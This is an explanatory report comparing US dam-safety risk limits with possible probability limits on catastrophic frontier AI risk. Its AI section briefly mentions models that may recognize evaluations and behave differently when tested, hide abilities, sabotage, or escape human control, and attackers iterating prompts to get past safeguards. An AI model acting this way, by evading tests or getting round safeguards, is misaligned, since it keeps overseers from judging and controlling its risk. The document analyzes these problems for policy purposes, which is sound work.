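| 1 | Very high: almost certain to fail within a few years in normal operation, or extremely high risk | Immediate: act now, with both interim measures and a permanent repair |
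| 2 | High: too likely to fail to assure public safety, or very high risk | Urgent: expedited action is probably necessary |
| 3 | Moderate: the risk to life is unacceptable except in unusual circumstances | High: the defects are a concern, and interim measures may be necessary |
| 4 | Low: the risk is low, but the dam may not meet all engineering guidelines | Moderate: a potential concern, but routine monitoring may be enough for now |
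| 5 | Normal: the dam meets all guidelines and the remaining risk is tolerable | Low: routine monitoring can manage the risk |

The label "moderate" means level 3 at the Corps but level 4 at Reclamation. A Corps dam can have an unacceptable risk and still be only moderately urgent, because the tolerable risk limit determines whether the Corps should act and the class helps determine how soon.

The hypothetical dam with three failure modes would probably be in the Corps' class 3, because its annualized life loss is twice the limit. The Bureau of Reclamation might rate it 4, because the dam fits one of the factors the Bureau lists for that rating, a total risk near the guideline with several failure modes contributing to it.

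Reclamation assigns the rating only after the team has argued for or against action, so that the rating does not become a new pass mark. The Corps' class affects what happens next more directly, because it determines which dams get interim measures and further study.

### From inspection to repair

The 2014 regulation of the Corps (USACE) describes how it assesses and reduces the risk from its dams. Inspectors visit every dam regularly, and an incident or a worrying finding can prompt a review of the dam's class. For dams in classes 1 to 3, the Corps adopts interim measures. Dams in classes 1 to 4 can then undergo an "issue evaluation study", which examines whether the suspected problem justifies a repair. If a repair is justified, a "dam safety modification study" compares ways to fix the problem. After construction, the Corps estimates the risk again and revises the class.

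If the example dam went through this process, the evaluation study might show that the earthquake risk was lower than expected and that the dam was already below the limit. Otherwise, the modification study would compare the $60 million repair with cheaper options, such as a warning system. If the Corps chose the repair, annualized life loss would fall from 0.002 to 0.0002. The dam would move to class 5 only if it also met the Corps' engineering guidelines.

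The dam would have to wait for funding before each study and again before construction. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Corps' special program for these studies concentrates on classes 1 and 2 and only sometimes includes class 3. Congress funds the construction of each repair as a separate budget item, and the Corps schedules the work when money is available, so the commitment to reach the limit "regardless of cost" has no deadline.

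At Isabella Dam in California, construction on the auxiliary dam was under way by June 2020, and the Corps finished the safety modification in 2022. The Corps publishes a map, based on modeling done before the repair, of the area that would flood if Isabella breached with its reservoir at the top of active storage. Making a breach less likely does not by itself shrink that area, so people downstream still need warnings and evacuation plans.

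The Bureau of Reclamation follows a similar process. It uses an issue evaluation to decide whether a problem requires risk reduction, and its leaders must then make a decision justifying the repair. A separate Reclamation policy requires a decision on every dam safety issue, which makes it harder to drop a problem quietly. Since 2015 the agency has been able to approve modifications costing up to $20 million on its own authority, up from $1.25 million. It would need Congress to authorize a $60 million repair.

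### Who pays for the repair

Local sponsors, the organizations that share the cost of a federal dam, may pay different amounts for safety work depending on why the dam is unsafe. According to the Congressional Research Service, the sponsor of a Corps dam pays 15 percent of its usual share if the work is needed because of new flood or earthquake data or changes in engineering practice, but the full share if the dam has worn out.

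Suppose a sponsor's usual share is 20 percent. The sponsor would pay $12 million of a $60 million repair if the problem was wear, but $1.8 million if the problem was a new flood estimate. Reclamation charges its sponsors 15 percent of the whole cost when the reason for the repair is new data or engineering practice, which would be $9 million.

The same tolerable risk limit applies to both problems because they put the people downstream in the same danger. The sponsor has a strong financial interest in how the agency describes the problem, and more reason to resist a repair for ordinary wear.

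### Reducing the risk while the dam waits

The Bureau of Reclamation lists interim measures roughly in order of cost and potential benefit. The cheapest are public education, updated emergency plans and closer monitoring. The middle of the list covers stockpiles of material for stopping a leak, early completion of part of the repair, and temporary structural work. Changes to operations and limits on the water level are among the most expensive.

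Reclamation wants interim measures to make a dam safer at a cost that is reasonable for the short time involved, but they do not have to bring the risk below the guideline. Among dams that exceed the guideline, it considers these measures more urgent where failure is relatively likely than where failure is very unlikely but would kill many people.

Holding the reservoir low can be expensive. Suppose doing so would halve the probability of every failure mode at the example dam. It would then prevent 0.001 expected deaths a year, worth $14,200, and about $41,500 a year in expected damage. The cost would exceed the benefit if the lost water and power were worth more than about $56,000 a year. But if nobody did anything during a ten-year wait, the dam would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of failing, and expected deaths would total 0.02.

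At the Bureau of Reclamation, only senior leaders can decide to lower a reservoir's normal operating level, and they must weigh the cost against the short-term benefit. The exception is when a dam is deteriorating quickly and could fail without direct action. According to Reclamation and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *State of the Infrastructure* (2024), some of the agencies' dams built more than 50 years ago must operate at reduced capacity to meet current safety, design and construction standards.

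### Where Reclamation does not let the line decide

Engineers at the Bureau of Reclamation begin with the agency's design standards and then analyze the risk to see whether the dam needs more protection. To depart from a standard, they must give practical reasons and obtain a waiver, and a low risk estimate alone is not enough. Reclamation does not want them to use the risk chart as a design tool, for example by choosing a spot on the chart for a new dam and working backward to the cheapest structure that would reach it.

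This rule protects against errors in the estimate. If a drain costs $1 million and the calculated risk is the same with or without it, an engineer who trusted the calculation would leave it out, even though the drain might stop a leak the team had not thought of.

Construction is another exception. Workers may lower the top of the dam, block the spillway or disconnect important instruments during the work, so the assumptions behind the ordinary estimate no longer hold. The Bureau of Reclamation also considers much of this risk voluntary, because the agency can choose another method or season, or temporarily give up some of the reservoir's benefits. Its teams therefore cannot cite an estimate below the guideline as proof that they have taken enough precautions.

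Yearly averages can be especially misleading here. Suppose a project creates a 1 in 500 chance of failure during one construction season. Averaged over the next 50 years, that is 1 in 25,000 a year, well below the basic guideline, but the people downstream face the whole 1 in 500 risk within a few months.

For construction, Reclamation has found it useful to plot the chance of failure through the year to show the months when the spillway must be available and work must stop. The agency also advises teams to consider floods at the high end of the estimated range. In some cases, a pessimistic estimate of the 100-year flood may be better for planning than an average estimate of the 1,000-year flood.

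The third exception is for new risk that Reclamation takes on by choice, as when it stores more water or lets a company add a power plant. Its policy of risk neutrality calls for no appreciable increase in risk. If a higher reservoir would raise a dam's failure probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, the dam might still be below the guideline, but Reclamation would expect engineers to look for design changes that offset the increase. If a significant increase remains, it generally rejects the proposal.

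If a dam's risk is already above the guideline, keeping it at the same level would not necessarily satisfy the policy. The Bureau of Reclamation normally expects reasonable confidence that the starting risk is below the guideline. Otherwise, a project could be called neutral even though it left an excessive risk in place.

The policy matters for projects such as the planned raise of B.F. Sisk Dam in California, which will let San Luis Reservoir hold another 130,000 acre-feet of water (about 42 billion gallons). More water can increase both the load on a dam and the damage from a breach. Since 2015, the Interior Department has been allowed to add new benefits such as storage to a project during a safety repair if the beneficiaries pay the additional costs. Under risk neutrality, the new storage should not offset the safety gained from the repair.

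### The Corps' guidance on risk-informed design

The US Army Corps of Engineers has given risk estimates a larger role in design than the Bureau of Reclamation has. In its October 2022 interim guidance, the Corps required a risk-informed approach for all dam and levee designs, including repairs. Engineers could use the risk estimate to tighten or relax a design criterion. For example, they could accept a factor of safety (the ratio of a structure's strength to the load on it) below the usual minimum.

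The Corps required engineers who made that choice to submit a risk assessment and explain the departure in a memorandum. Local and regional safety officers had to approve the memorandum, and a senior safety group had to endorse it. Under a "do no harm" principle, a design also should not increase the risk people currently face. For example, a dam with a 1 in a million chance of failing could not become much riskier just because the limit was 1 in 10,000.

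The same guidance weakened the commitment to reach the limit regardless of cost. It allowed an exception for dams as well as levees if reducing the risk was impossible or "impractical (i.e. costs exceed the benefits)". A dam could therefore be left above the limit just because reducing its risk failed a net-benefit test.

To qualify for the exception, a dam's risk from failures before overtopping should be at least ten times lower than its risk from overtopping. The example dam would not qualify, because internal erosion and earthquakes together cause 0.0011 expected deaths a year and overtopping causes 0.0009. To meet the condition, the Corps would have to cut the risk from the first two causes to 0.00009. The total would then be 0.00099, just below the limit, so the dam would no longer need an exception.

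The 2022 guidance also allowed the US Army Corps of Engineers to call a risk tolerable if the Corps was making progress on its recommendations for managing that risk. A dam above the limit might therefore count as tolerable while awaiting repair. The Corps said it would judge tolerability from the federal government's perspective, "not an individual's or community's perception". This is hard to reconcile with a definition of tolerable risk that depends on what society is willing to live with.

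The provisions described here are from the 2022 version, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers replaced with Revision 1 in August 2025. The revision is still interim guidance for current and future dam and levee projects, and the Corps plans to incorporate it into its 2014 dam safety regulation and its levee manual. The Whole Building Design Guide, an online library of federal construction standards, lists Corps bulletins through June 2026 and lists no later revision.

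The permanent rules have taken longer than the Corps expected. Snorteland, Vroman and Arcement (2020), in *Experience Using Risk-Informed Design Standards*, described a five-year period in which the Corps would combine risk concepts with traditional standards while it revised its manuals. The Corps' *Spillway Inspection Instructions* still cited the 2014 regulation in February 2026.

Those instructions add a detailed checklist for concrete spillways like the one that broke up at Oroville. Inspectors must look at joints, drains and anchors, and at whether water could erode the ground underneath. They must also inspect a spillway after its first flow and after any significant flow.

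Another recent bulletin, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Incorporating Resilience to Nonstationary Hydrometeorological Conditions in USACE Civil Works* (2026), affects the flood estimates. It warns that past weather records alone may no longer be reliable where conditions are changing. If extreme floods became twice as likely at the example dam, its annualized life loss would rise from 0.002 to 0.0029 with no change to the dam.

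### What happened across all the dams

In 2005 the Corps began a quick screening of its whole inventory to find the most dangerous dams. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Program Activities*, it screened about 694 dams and found that more than 300, or more than 40 percent of the inventory, were "actionable", meaning they posed moderate to extremely high risks. The screening used only information already available, so it was better suited to choosing dams for study than to measuring their risk.

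A dam can move to a less urgent class because it was repaired or because a new study found that the original risk estimate was too high. New houses downstream can move a dam to a more urgent class. A drop in the number of dams in classes 1 and 2 would be encouraging, but it would not show how much of the drop came from repairs.

Spending is also hard to connect to risk. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2025) reports that the 2021 infrastructure act provided about $3 billion for dam safety nationwide, though Congress later redirected $364 million of it. It also reports that federal dam safety programs still receive less each year than Congress has authorized.

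The same act provided much larger sums for the two agencies' general work, including $17.1 billion for the Corps' civil works and $8.3 billion for Reclamation's water infrastructure. The Bureau of Reclamation and U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reported that Reclamation had allocated $2.9 billion to 420 projects by December 2023. These totals include money for canals, locks and other structures, so they do not measure what the agencies spent to bring dams below the limits.

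The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 estimate by the Association of State Dam Safety Officials of a $75.7 billion repair backlog for US dams that the federal government does not own. The estimate therefore leaves out the two agencies' dams.

### Has the risk fallen?

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers says in *How Flood Mapping Tools Help USACE Decide to Invest* (2025) that its Risk Management Center has saved taxpayers billions of dollars over 15 years by directing money to the most critical structures, but it gives no measure of how much the risk fell. The United States Society on Dams, in its statement *National Investment in US Dam and Levee Safety* (2025), credits agencies such as the Corps and FERC with reducing failures, but it wrote the statement to argue for continued funding.

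The record of failures is reassuring but limited. The Congressional Research Service's list of notable dam failures and incidents since 2000 includes no Corps or Reclamation dam that breached. If none did from 2000 through 2022, the record covers 23 years without a breach across the Corps' 746 dams and Reclamation's 360 high- and significant-hazard dams and dikes.

| Average yearly chance of failure per dam | Expected failures in 23 years | Chance of no failures |
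|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.3 | 28% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 78% |

A record with no failures would therefore be fairly good evidence that the average dam's probability of failure was not far above the limit of 1 in 10,000. It would be weak evidence of whether repairs had reduced the average from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000, because no failures would be the most likely result either way.

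Floods can provide a more direct test. Hurricanes in 2017 filled reservoirs to record levels at the Corps' Addicks and Barker Dams near Houston and at Herbert Hoover Dike in Florida. Internal erosion tends to cause failures at or near record levels, but all three structures held. Even if each had a 10 percent chance of failing, however, there was a 73 percent chance that all three would survive.

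The agencies' risk estimates can fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose an agency has ten dams, each with an estimated 0.002 deaths a year. Repairs cut the risk at two of them by 90 percent, lowering the estimated total by 0.0036 deaths a year. New studies then halve the estimates for four others, lowering the total by another 0.004. More than half of the combined 0.0076 reduction came from studies that changed nothing at the dams. The studies could still be valuable if they corrected real errors and freed money for more dangerous dams.

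Physical changes to a dam are the best evidence that its risk has fallen. Installing a filter where soil could escape, for example, probably makes the dam safer, even if nobody can say exactly how much. Another sign of progress is that 97 percent of federally owned high-hazard dams had emergency action plans in January 2023, although a plan helps only if officials issue the warning in time and people can leave.

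Meanwhile, the potential harm from dam failures has grown. The number of high-hazard US dams rose from 9,921 in 2000 to 14,934 in 2023. The Federal Emergency Management Agency attributes such changes mainly to development near dams. If an agency halves a dam's chance of failure but the number of people who would die doubles, expected deaths stay the same.

The Congressional Research Service listed the effectiveness of risk-informed practices as an open issue for Congress in its 2023 update of the overview that Normand first published in 2019.

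Counting incidents that stop short of failure could provide evidence sooner, because they are more common. States reported 581 such incidents and 270 failures between 2000 and 2020. However, reporting is voluntary and covers few private or local dams. An agency that inspects more carefully may also find more incidents even as its dams get safer, so the count would be useful only alongside a record of how thoroughly the agency inspected them.

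## What would a dam-style limit on catastrophic AI risk look like, and could it be checked?

A dam-style limit on AI would cap the yearly probability of a catastrophe, with a lower cap for larger death tolls. Current policy on *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, instead mostly sets limits based on what a model can do.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also describe *compute thresholds*, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They consider capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a very imperfect one, useful mainly for choosing which models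 to examine.

Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether safeguards stop them and how well society is prepared. Suppose two companies train models that are equally good at helping to design a weapon. One company gives only 50 vetted scientists access to its model, and the other lets anyone download its model. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but the second poses a much greater risk.

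Capability thresholds resemble the design standards that dam engineers relied on before they estimated risk. A company can test whether a model performs a task, just as an engineer can check whether a dam would withstand a given flood, without estimating a tiny probability. But neither test shows how much risk remains or how much a safeguard reduces it.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A regulator can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid treating one more strictly than the other. A company that commits to a number in advance will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company also remains free to choose its safeguards.

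### Proposals without numbers

Koessler and colleagues do not propose a number. In their example, the chance of criminals using an AI system to do X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They want companies to start experimenting with such limits but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight categories of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination. Its recommendations are based mostly on capabilities. For example, a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. The paper's examples of thresholds that include probabilities use the placeholders x, y and z percent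 instead of numbers.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They outline a system in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare the estimates with a limit set in advance. They deliberately leave policymakers to set the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability thresholds are still the most common way to decide whether a frontier AI risk is acceptable.

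A regulator could borrow a risk limit from another industry, but the limit would depend largely on which industry it chose. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### What laws and companies require

The European Union's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of a risk. Its Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Touzet and colleagues note that the code calls on developers to model systemic risks. The code leaves developers to define the criteria for accepting those risks.

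California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain their thresholds. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not a maximum probability. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, existing company frameworks served as a foundation for both laws.

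OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. OpenAI (2026) later published a document on how its practices align with California's law and the EU code, but kept the earlier framework as its foundation. Based on test results and expert assessments, OpenAI has since concluded that it "cannot rule out" that its models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models one level lower, at "High". The rating describes what a model may be able to do, not the chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Koessler and colleagues described it in 2024, also used capability thresholds.

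Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs capability thresholds with recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make certain weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not define "significantly" as a yearly probability. It took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

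The policy also requires regular risk reports, which Anthropic (2026) says "quantify risk" across its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and unknown severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". (*Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Most people would call both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million very unlikely, so a regulator could compare such claims with a dam-style limit only if each phrase stood for a range of probabilities.

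None of these laws or company policies sets a maximum yearly probability of catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they state how much risk they will accept, and gives one framework 7 percent on that measure. It recommends that the company state a maximum for each type of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

### Translating the dam rules

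Most parts of the dam guidelines have a counterpart for AI, but some of the counterparts are much harder to define.

| Dam guidelines | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| One dam or reservoir | One model, all of a developer's models, or the whole industry |
| A failure mode that ends in a breach | A chain of events that ends in mass deaths, such as a terrorist attack planned with AI help |
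| The same flood without a breach | The same world without the model |
| The person most exposed | Anyone an attack could reach, or everyone alive |
| The owner's duty to keep reducing risk | The developer's duty to keep adding practicable safeguards |

A limit for each model, like a limit for each reservoir, would let the total risk grow with the number of models. If ten developers each had ten models, and each model had a 1 in a billion yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the industry's yearly chance of causing one could be as high as 1 in 10 million. An industry-wide limit would avoid this, but a regulator would have to divide it among competitors and revise the shares when a new company entered.

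AI developers also affect one another's risks more than dam owners do. Anthropic previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development. That argument supports an industry-wide limit, but each company can also use it to justify not stopping.

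A dam stands for decades, so a yearly probability describes its risk well. A company may replace an AI model within months, but the consequences of releasing it can last much longer. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit companies' business cycles, but note that it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. For a model that anyone can download, a regulator would need to limit the total chance of harm from the release, because the developer cannot take the model back.

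A dam breach is a clear physical event, but an AI disaster may have no single moment of failure. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could, through sabotage, permanently and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. Because the sabotage would come before any catastrophe, analysts would have to estimate how much it raised that chance. If sabotage had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of happening and would raise the probability of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, it would add 1 in 100,000 to the risk.

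The Corps counts only the deaths that a breach adds to those the same flood would cause anyway. The AI equivalent is *marginal risk*, the increase in risk compared with a world without the model. Koessler and colleagues want to measure this increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. For a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, they would count the whole risk.

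The world without the model is less clearly defined. If it includes competitors' models, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. If it includes the company's own previous model, the risk can grow with each release. Twenty models that each added 1 in a billion would together add 1 in 50 million, even though every release met the limit.

A fixed baseline prevents this. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares the help a model gives with the help available in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The comparison becomes more hypothetical every year, but the company can't weaken the limit by releasing more models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers use inconsistent baselines, so two companies could report the same marginal risk and mean different things.

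A dam endangers people in a particular valley, while a catastrophe caused by AI could reach anyone. If it killed everyone, each person's individual risk would equal the probability of the catastrophe. The Corps' individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow 820,000 expected deaths a year among 8.2 billion people, and about a 1 percent chance of human extinction per century. An individual limit that protects a family below a dam reasonably well would therefore be far too weak for AI, and most of the protection would have to come from the societal limit.

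**The continuing duty.** *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies ALARP to frontier AI. It observes that an existential catastrophe can appear infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of one would dominate a risk assessment. It suggests that ALARP eases this problem because a developer could deploy a system when the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

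But ALARP does not solve the problem by itself. If the harm were infinite, no finite cost would be disproportionate to even a tiny reduction in its probability. Counting only people alive today makes the death toll finite, but leaving out future generations is a moral choice. Also, in dam safety, ALARP applies to risks already below a fixed limit. If nobody could show that an AI system was below the limit, relying on ALARP alone would mean judging the risk by cost from the start.

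A developer must also keep enough control over its model to carry out the duty. A dam owner can lower the reservoir after finding a leak, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it. Raman and colleagues point out that a developer cannot do this once it has released an *open-weight* model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download. They recommend a larger margin of safety for such models, such as a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

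### Extending the line to a million deaths and beyond

The Corps' societal limit allows a yearly probability of 0.001 divided by the number of deaths. It has no lower bound, whereas Reclamation's guideline never falls below 1 in a million. The table extends both to disasters far larger than any dam failure.

| Deaths | Corps' line | Expected deaths a year on the Corps' line | Reclamation's floor | Expected deaths a year at the floor |
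|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 8.2 billion | About 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 8,200 |

A yearly chance of 1 in 8 trillion means one event every 8 trillion years on average, or about 600 times the age of the universe. Nobody could demonstrate a probability that low for a complex technology. A floor at 1 in a million per year is closer to the probabilities engineers claim to estimate, but at the largest death toll it would allow about 8 million times as many expected deaths as the line would.

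Neither agency designed its rule for these numbers. Reclamation justifies its floor partly on the grounds that dams compete for repair money, which has no obvious relevance to how much risk of human extinction an AI company should be allowed to impose. The Corps' figure of 0.001 expected deaths a year applies to one dam, so applying it to a worldwide industry would be a new decision about what people should tolerate.

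Another option is to rule out the largest disasters, as Hong Kong does for hazardous plants with a vertical cutoff at 1,000 deaths. Touzet and colleagues argue that the harm from some AI risks would be so severe that its probability must be zero. They want developers to provide *deterministic* evidence, which shows that a system will withstand a specified danger without estimating how likely the danger is. They acknowledge that nobody can currently provide this for advanced AI, so a strict version of the rule would prohibit any system that might cause such a disaster.

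### What the first estimates found

The most detailed quantitative work deals with less extreme harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by highly capable states. They measured each risk in dollars:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

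They calculated an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and multiplying the conditional probabilities, as dam engineers do with an event tree. They first estimated the risk from attackers with little or no AI, then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly hard problems from two cybersecurity tests. They combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

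As with dams, modest errors in each factor multiply together. If the experts overestimated all four by 50 percent, the expected loss would appear to rise about fivefold even if AI had no effect.

Nine cybersecurity experts studied one of the scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, discuss the results with the others, and then revise the estimates. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave wide ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously, but others did not. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure three times lower.

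Estimating all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model, prompted to answer as five different specialists. For the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

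The AI available in 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected losses fell in the other two, and Murray and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the language model's narrower ranges, which removed some of the very high values in the starting estimates. The apparent safety gain may therefore come from the method rather than the AI. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree.

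Cybercrime is also easier to study than an unprecedented catastrophe, because it happens often and leaves some records. For rarer harms, Touzet and colleagues describe a study by Righetti that uses historical evidence, expert judgment and forecasting to convert capability test results into estimates of bioterrorism risk. They also describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues, who sort risks into broad bands of severity and likelihood because they think precise probabilities would be unjustified.

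Experiments can replace some of the guesses. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence than a written test of the models' knowledge because it measured what people could do with the models' help.

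Even so, the trial supplies only one input to a risk estimate, and its precision is limited. If half of the 153 novices had AI help and 10 percent of each group succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 10 percentage points either way. The trial then could not rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. It also could not show how many people would attempt an attack, what experienced groups could achieve, or how much newer models would help.

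### Could a developer show that it meets the limit?

Dam agencies can check their estimates against a long operating record. If a group of similar systems has had no failures, its annual failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3 divided by the combined years of operation observed. The Corps and Reclamation have roughly 25,000 dam-years since 2000 without a known breach, which suggests an average rate no higher than about 1.2 in 10,000 per year.

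By the same calculation, a hundred models in use for three years without a catastrophe would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 100 per model each year. Showing that it was below 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion model-years. Even the 300 model-years might be weak evidence about the next model, because its abilities could be very different.

Engineers also understand much of how a dam works from physics. They know how water pressure loads a wall, though they struggle to predict internal erosion. AI developers run an optimization procedure that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, rather than designing a model's internal workings part by part. Touzet and colleagues note that this leaves developers without a complete blueprint of the system's logic. Nuclear regulators can choose a list of severe accidents and test whether a reactor would survive each one.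 Touzet and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to define a complete and stable list for a general-purpose model.

Dam inspectors can miss a leak, but people testing an AI system must also consider whether it behaves differently during a test. Anthropic's risk report lists as possible that its models recognize evaluations more often than the company believes, and that they have stronger hidden abilities than it has found.

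Another difficulty is that someone trying to misuse a model can keep changing tactics until a safeguard fails, whereas a flood does not adapt to a dam's defenses. Suppose a million random test prompts all fail to get past a filter. If attackers' prompts were equally random, fewer than about 3 in a million would succeed. But attackers choose their prompts and can share the ones that work, so their success rate could be much higher.

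A shared flaw can make several safeguards almost as weak as one. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would all fail in the same attempt once in a billion. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a common flaw disables all three, the chance that they all fail rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher. Models trained in similar ways might also share flaws, so one technique for bypassing safeguards could work on several companies' products.

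The Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies the safety of US submarines, does not accept probabilistic estimates as evidence because nobody can verify them. It requires measurements and tests showing that a submarine meets fixed requirements. Touzet and colleagues report that the program's engineers still use probabilities to study new technologies, such as lithium-ion batteries. A similar rule for AI would allow risk estimates to guide research and safeguards, but developers could not use them to prove that a system was safe enough.

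A strict limit would also give companies a reason to estimate their risk as low. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use the uncertainty to get the results they want, and suggest asking different experts to estimate different steps of an attack so that nobody controls the overall estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates. They would need to combine private information from companies, which know most about their models, and from governments, which know most about possible attackers.

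### What rough estimates can do

A rough estimate can show that a risk is far over the limit, even if it could never show that a risk is under it. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 1,000, where the extended dam line allows 1 in a billion. If their estimate were 10,000 times too high, the true chance would be 1 in 10 million, still 100 times the limit. An estimate of 1 in 10 billion would be much less useful for showing compliance, because the true chance would reach the limit if the estimate were only ten times too low.

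Because of this asymmetry, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator had to prove a violation, developers could continue whenever the evidence was unclear. If developers had to prove compliance with the limit, they could not release any system that might plausibly cause such a disaster. The Corps faces a milder version of this problem with its largest dams and leaves the decision to officials. Raman and colleagues would err on the side of safety, and suggest that developers could compare the upper end of an estimate's range, rather than its average, with the threshold.

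Another reply is to use safety cases, which, like Reclamation's for dams, are written arguments that combine tests, engineering evidence and judgment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes this kind of assurance as promising for frontier AI, and Anthropic's demand for a "strong argument" is similar. An outside reviewer can question each step of the argument even when nobody can calculate the total risk reliably.

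METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how such a review can work. METR, which evaluates frontier models, studied a private version of Anthropic's August report along with extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could redact private information from the published review, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had. The review tested the company's reasoning more thoroughly than an outsider with only the public report could have, but it did not establish a yearly probability.

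A safety case also cannot support a very low risk estimate unless every part of it is extremely likely to be correct. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a 99 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 90 percent chance of holding. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000 if the argument failed. The overall yearly risk would then be at least about 1 in 100,000, even if the system would pose no risk were every claim true.

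Koessler and colleagues' solution is to use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would first choose the limit. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit with a given set of safeguards. Companies would mainly test for those abilities, because capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would let the limit inform decisions but not determine them.

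Suppose two groups a year try to carry out an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model. Under the dam line, the model may add at most 1 in a million to the yearly probability of a successful attack. If safeguards deny the model's help to 99 percent of such groups, the model may raise the chance of success for a group that does get help from 0.1 percent to at most 0.105 percent.

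A trial would need more than 6 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If the regulator instead let the model add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability, the threshold would be a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. A trial with about 2,200 people in each group could probably detect that rise, but the limit would allow 0.1 expected deaths a year, a hundred times what the Corps allows for a dam. Researchers could use smaller trials by testing easier steps, as Hong and colleagues did with basic laboratory tasks. Experts would then have to estimate how success at those steps affects the chance of a complete attack.

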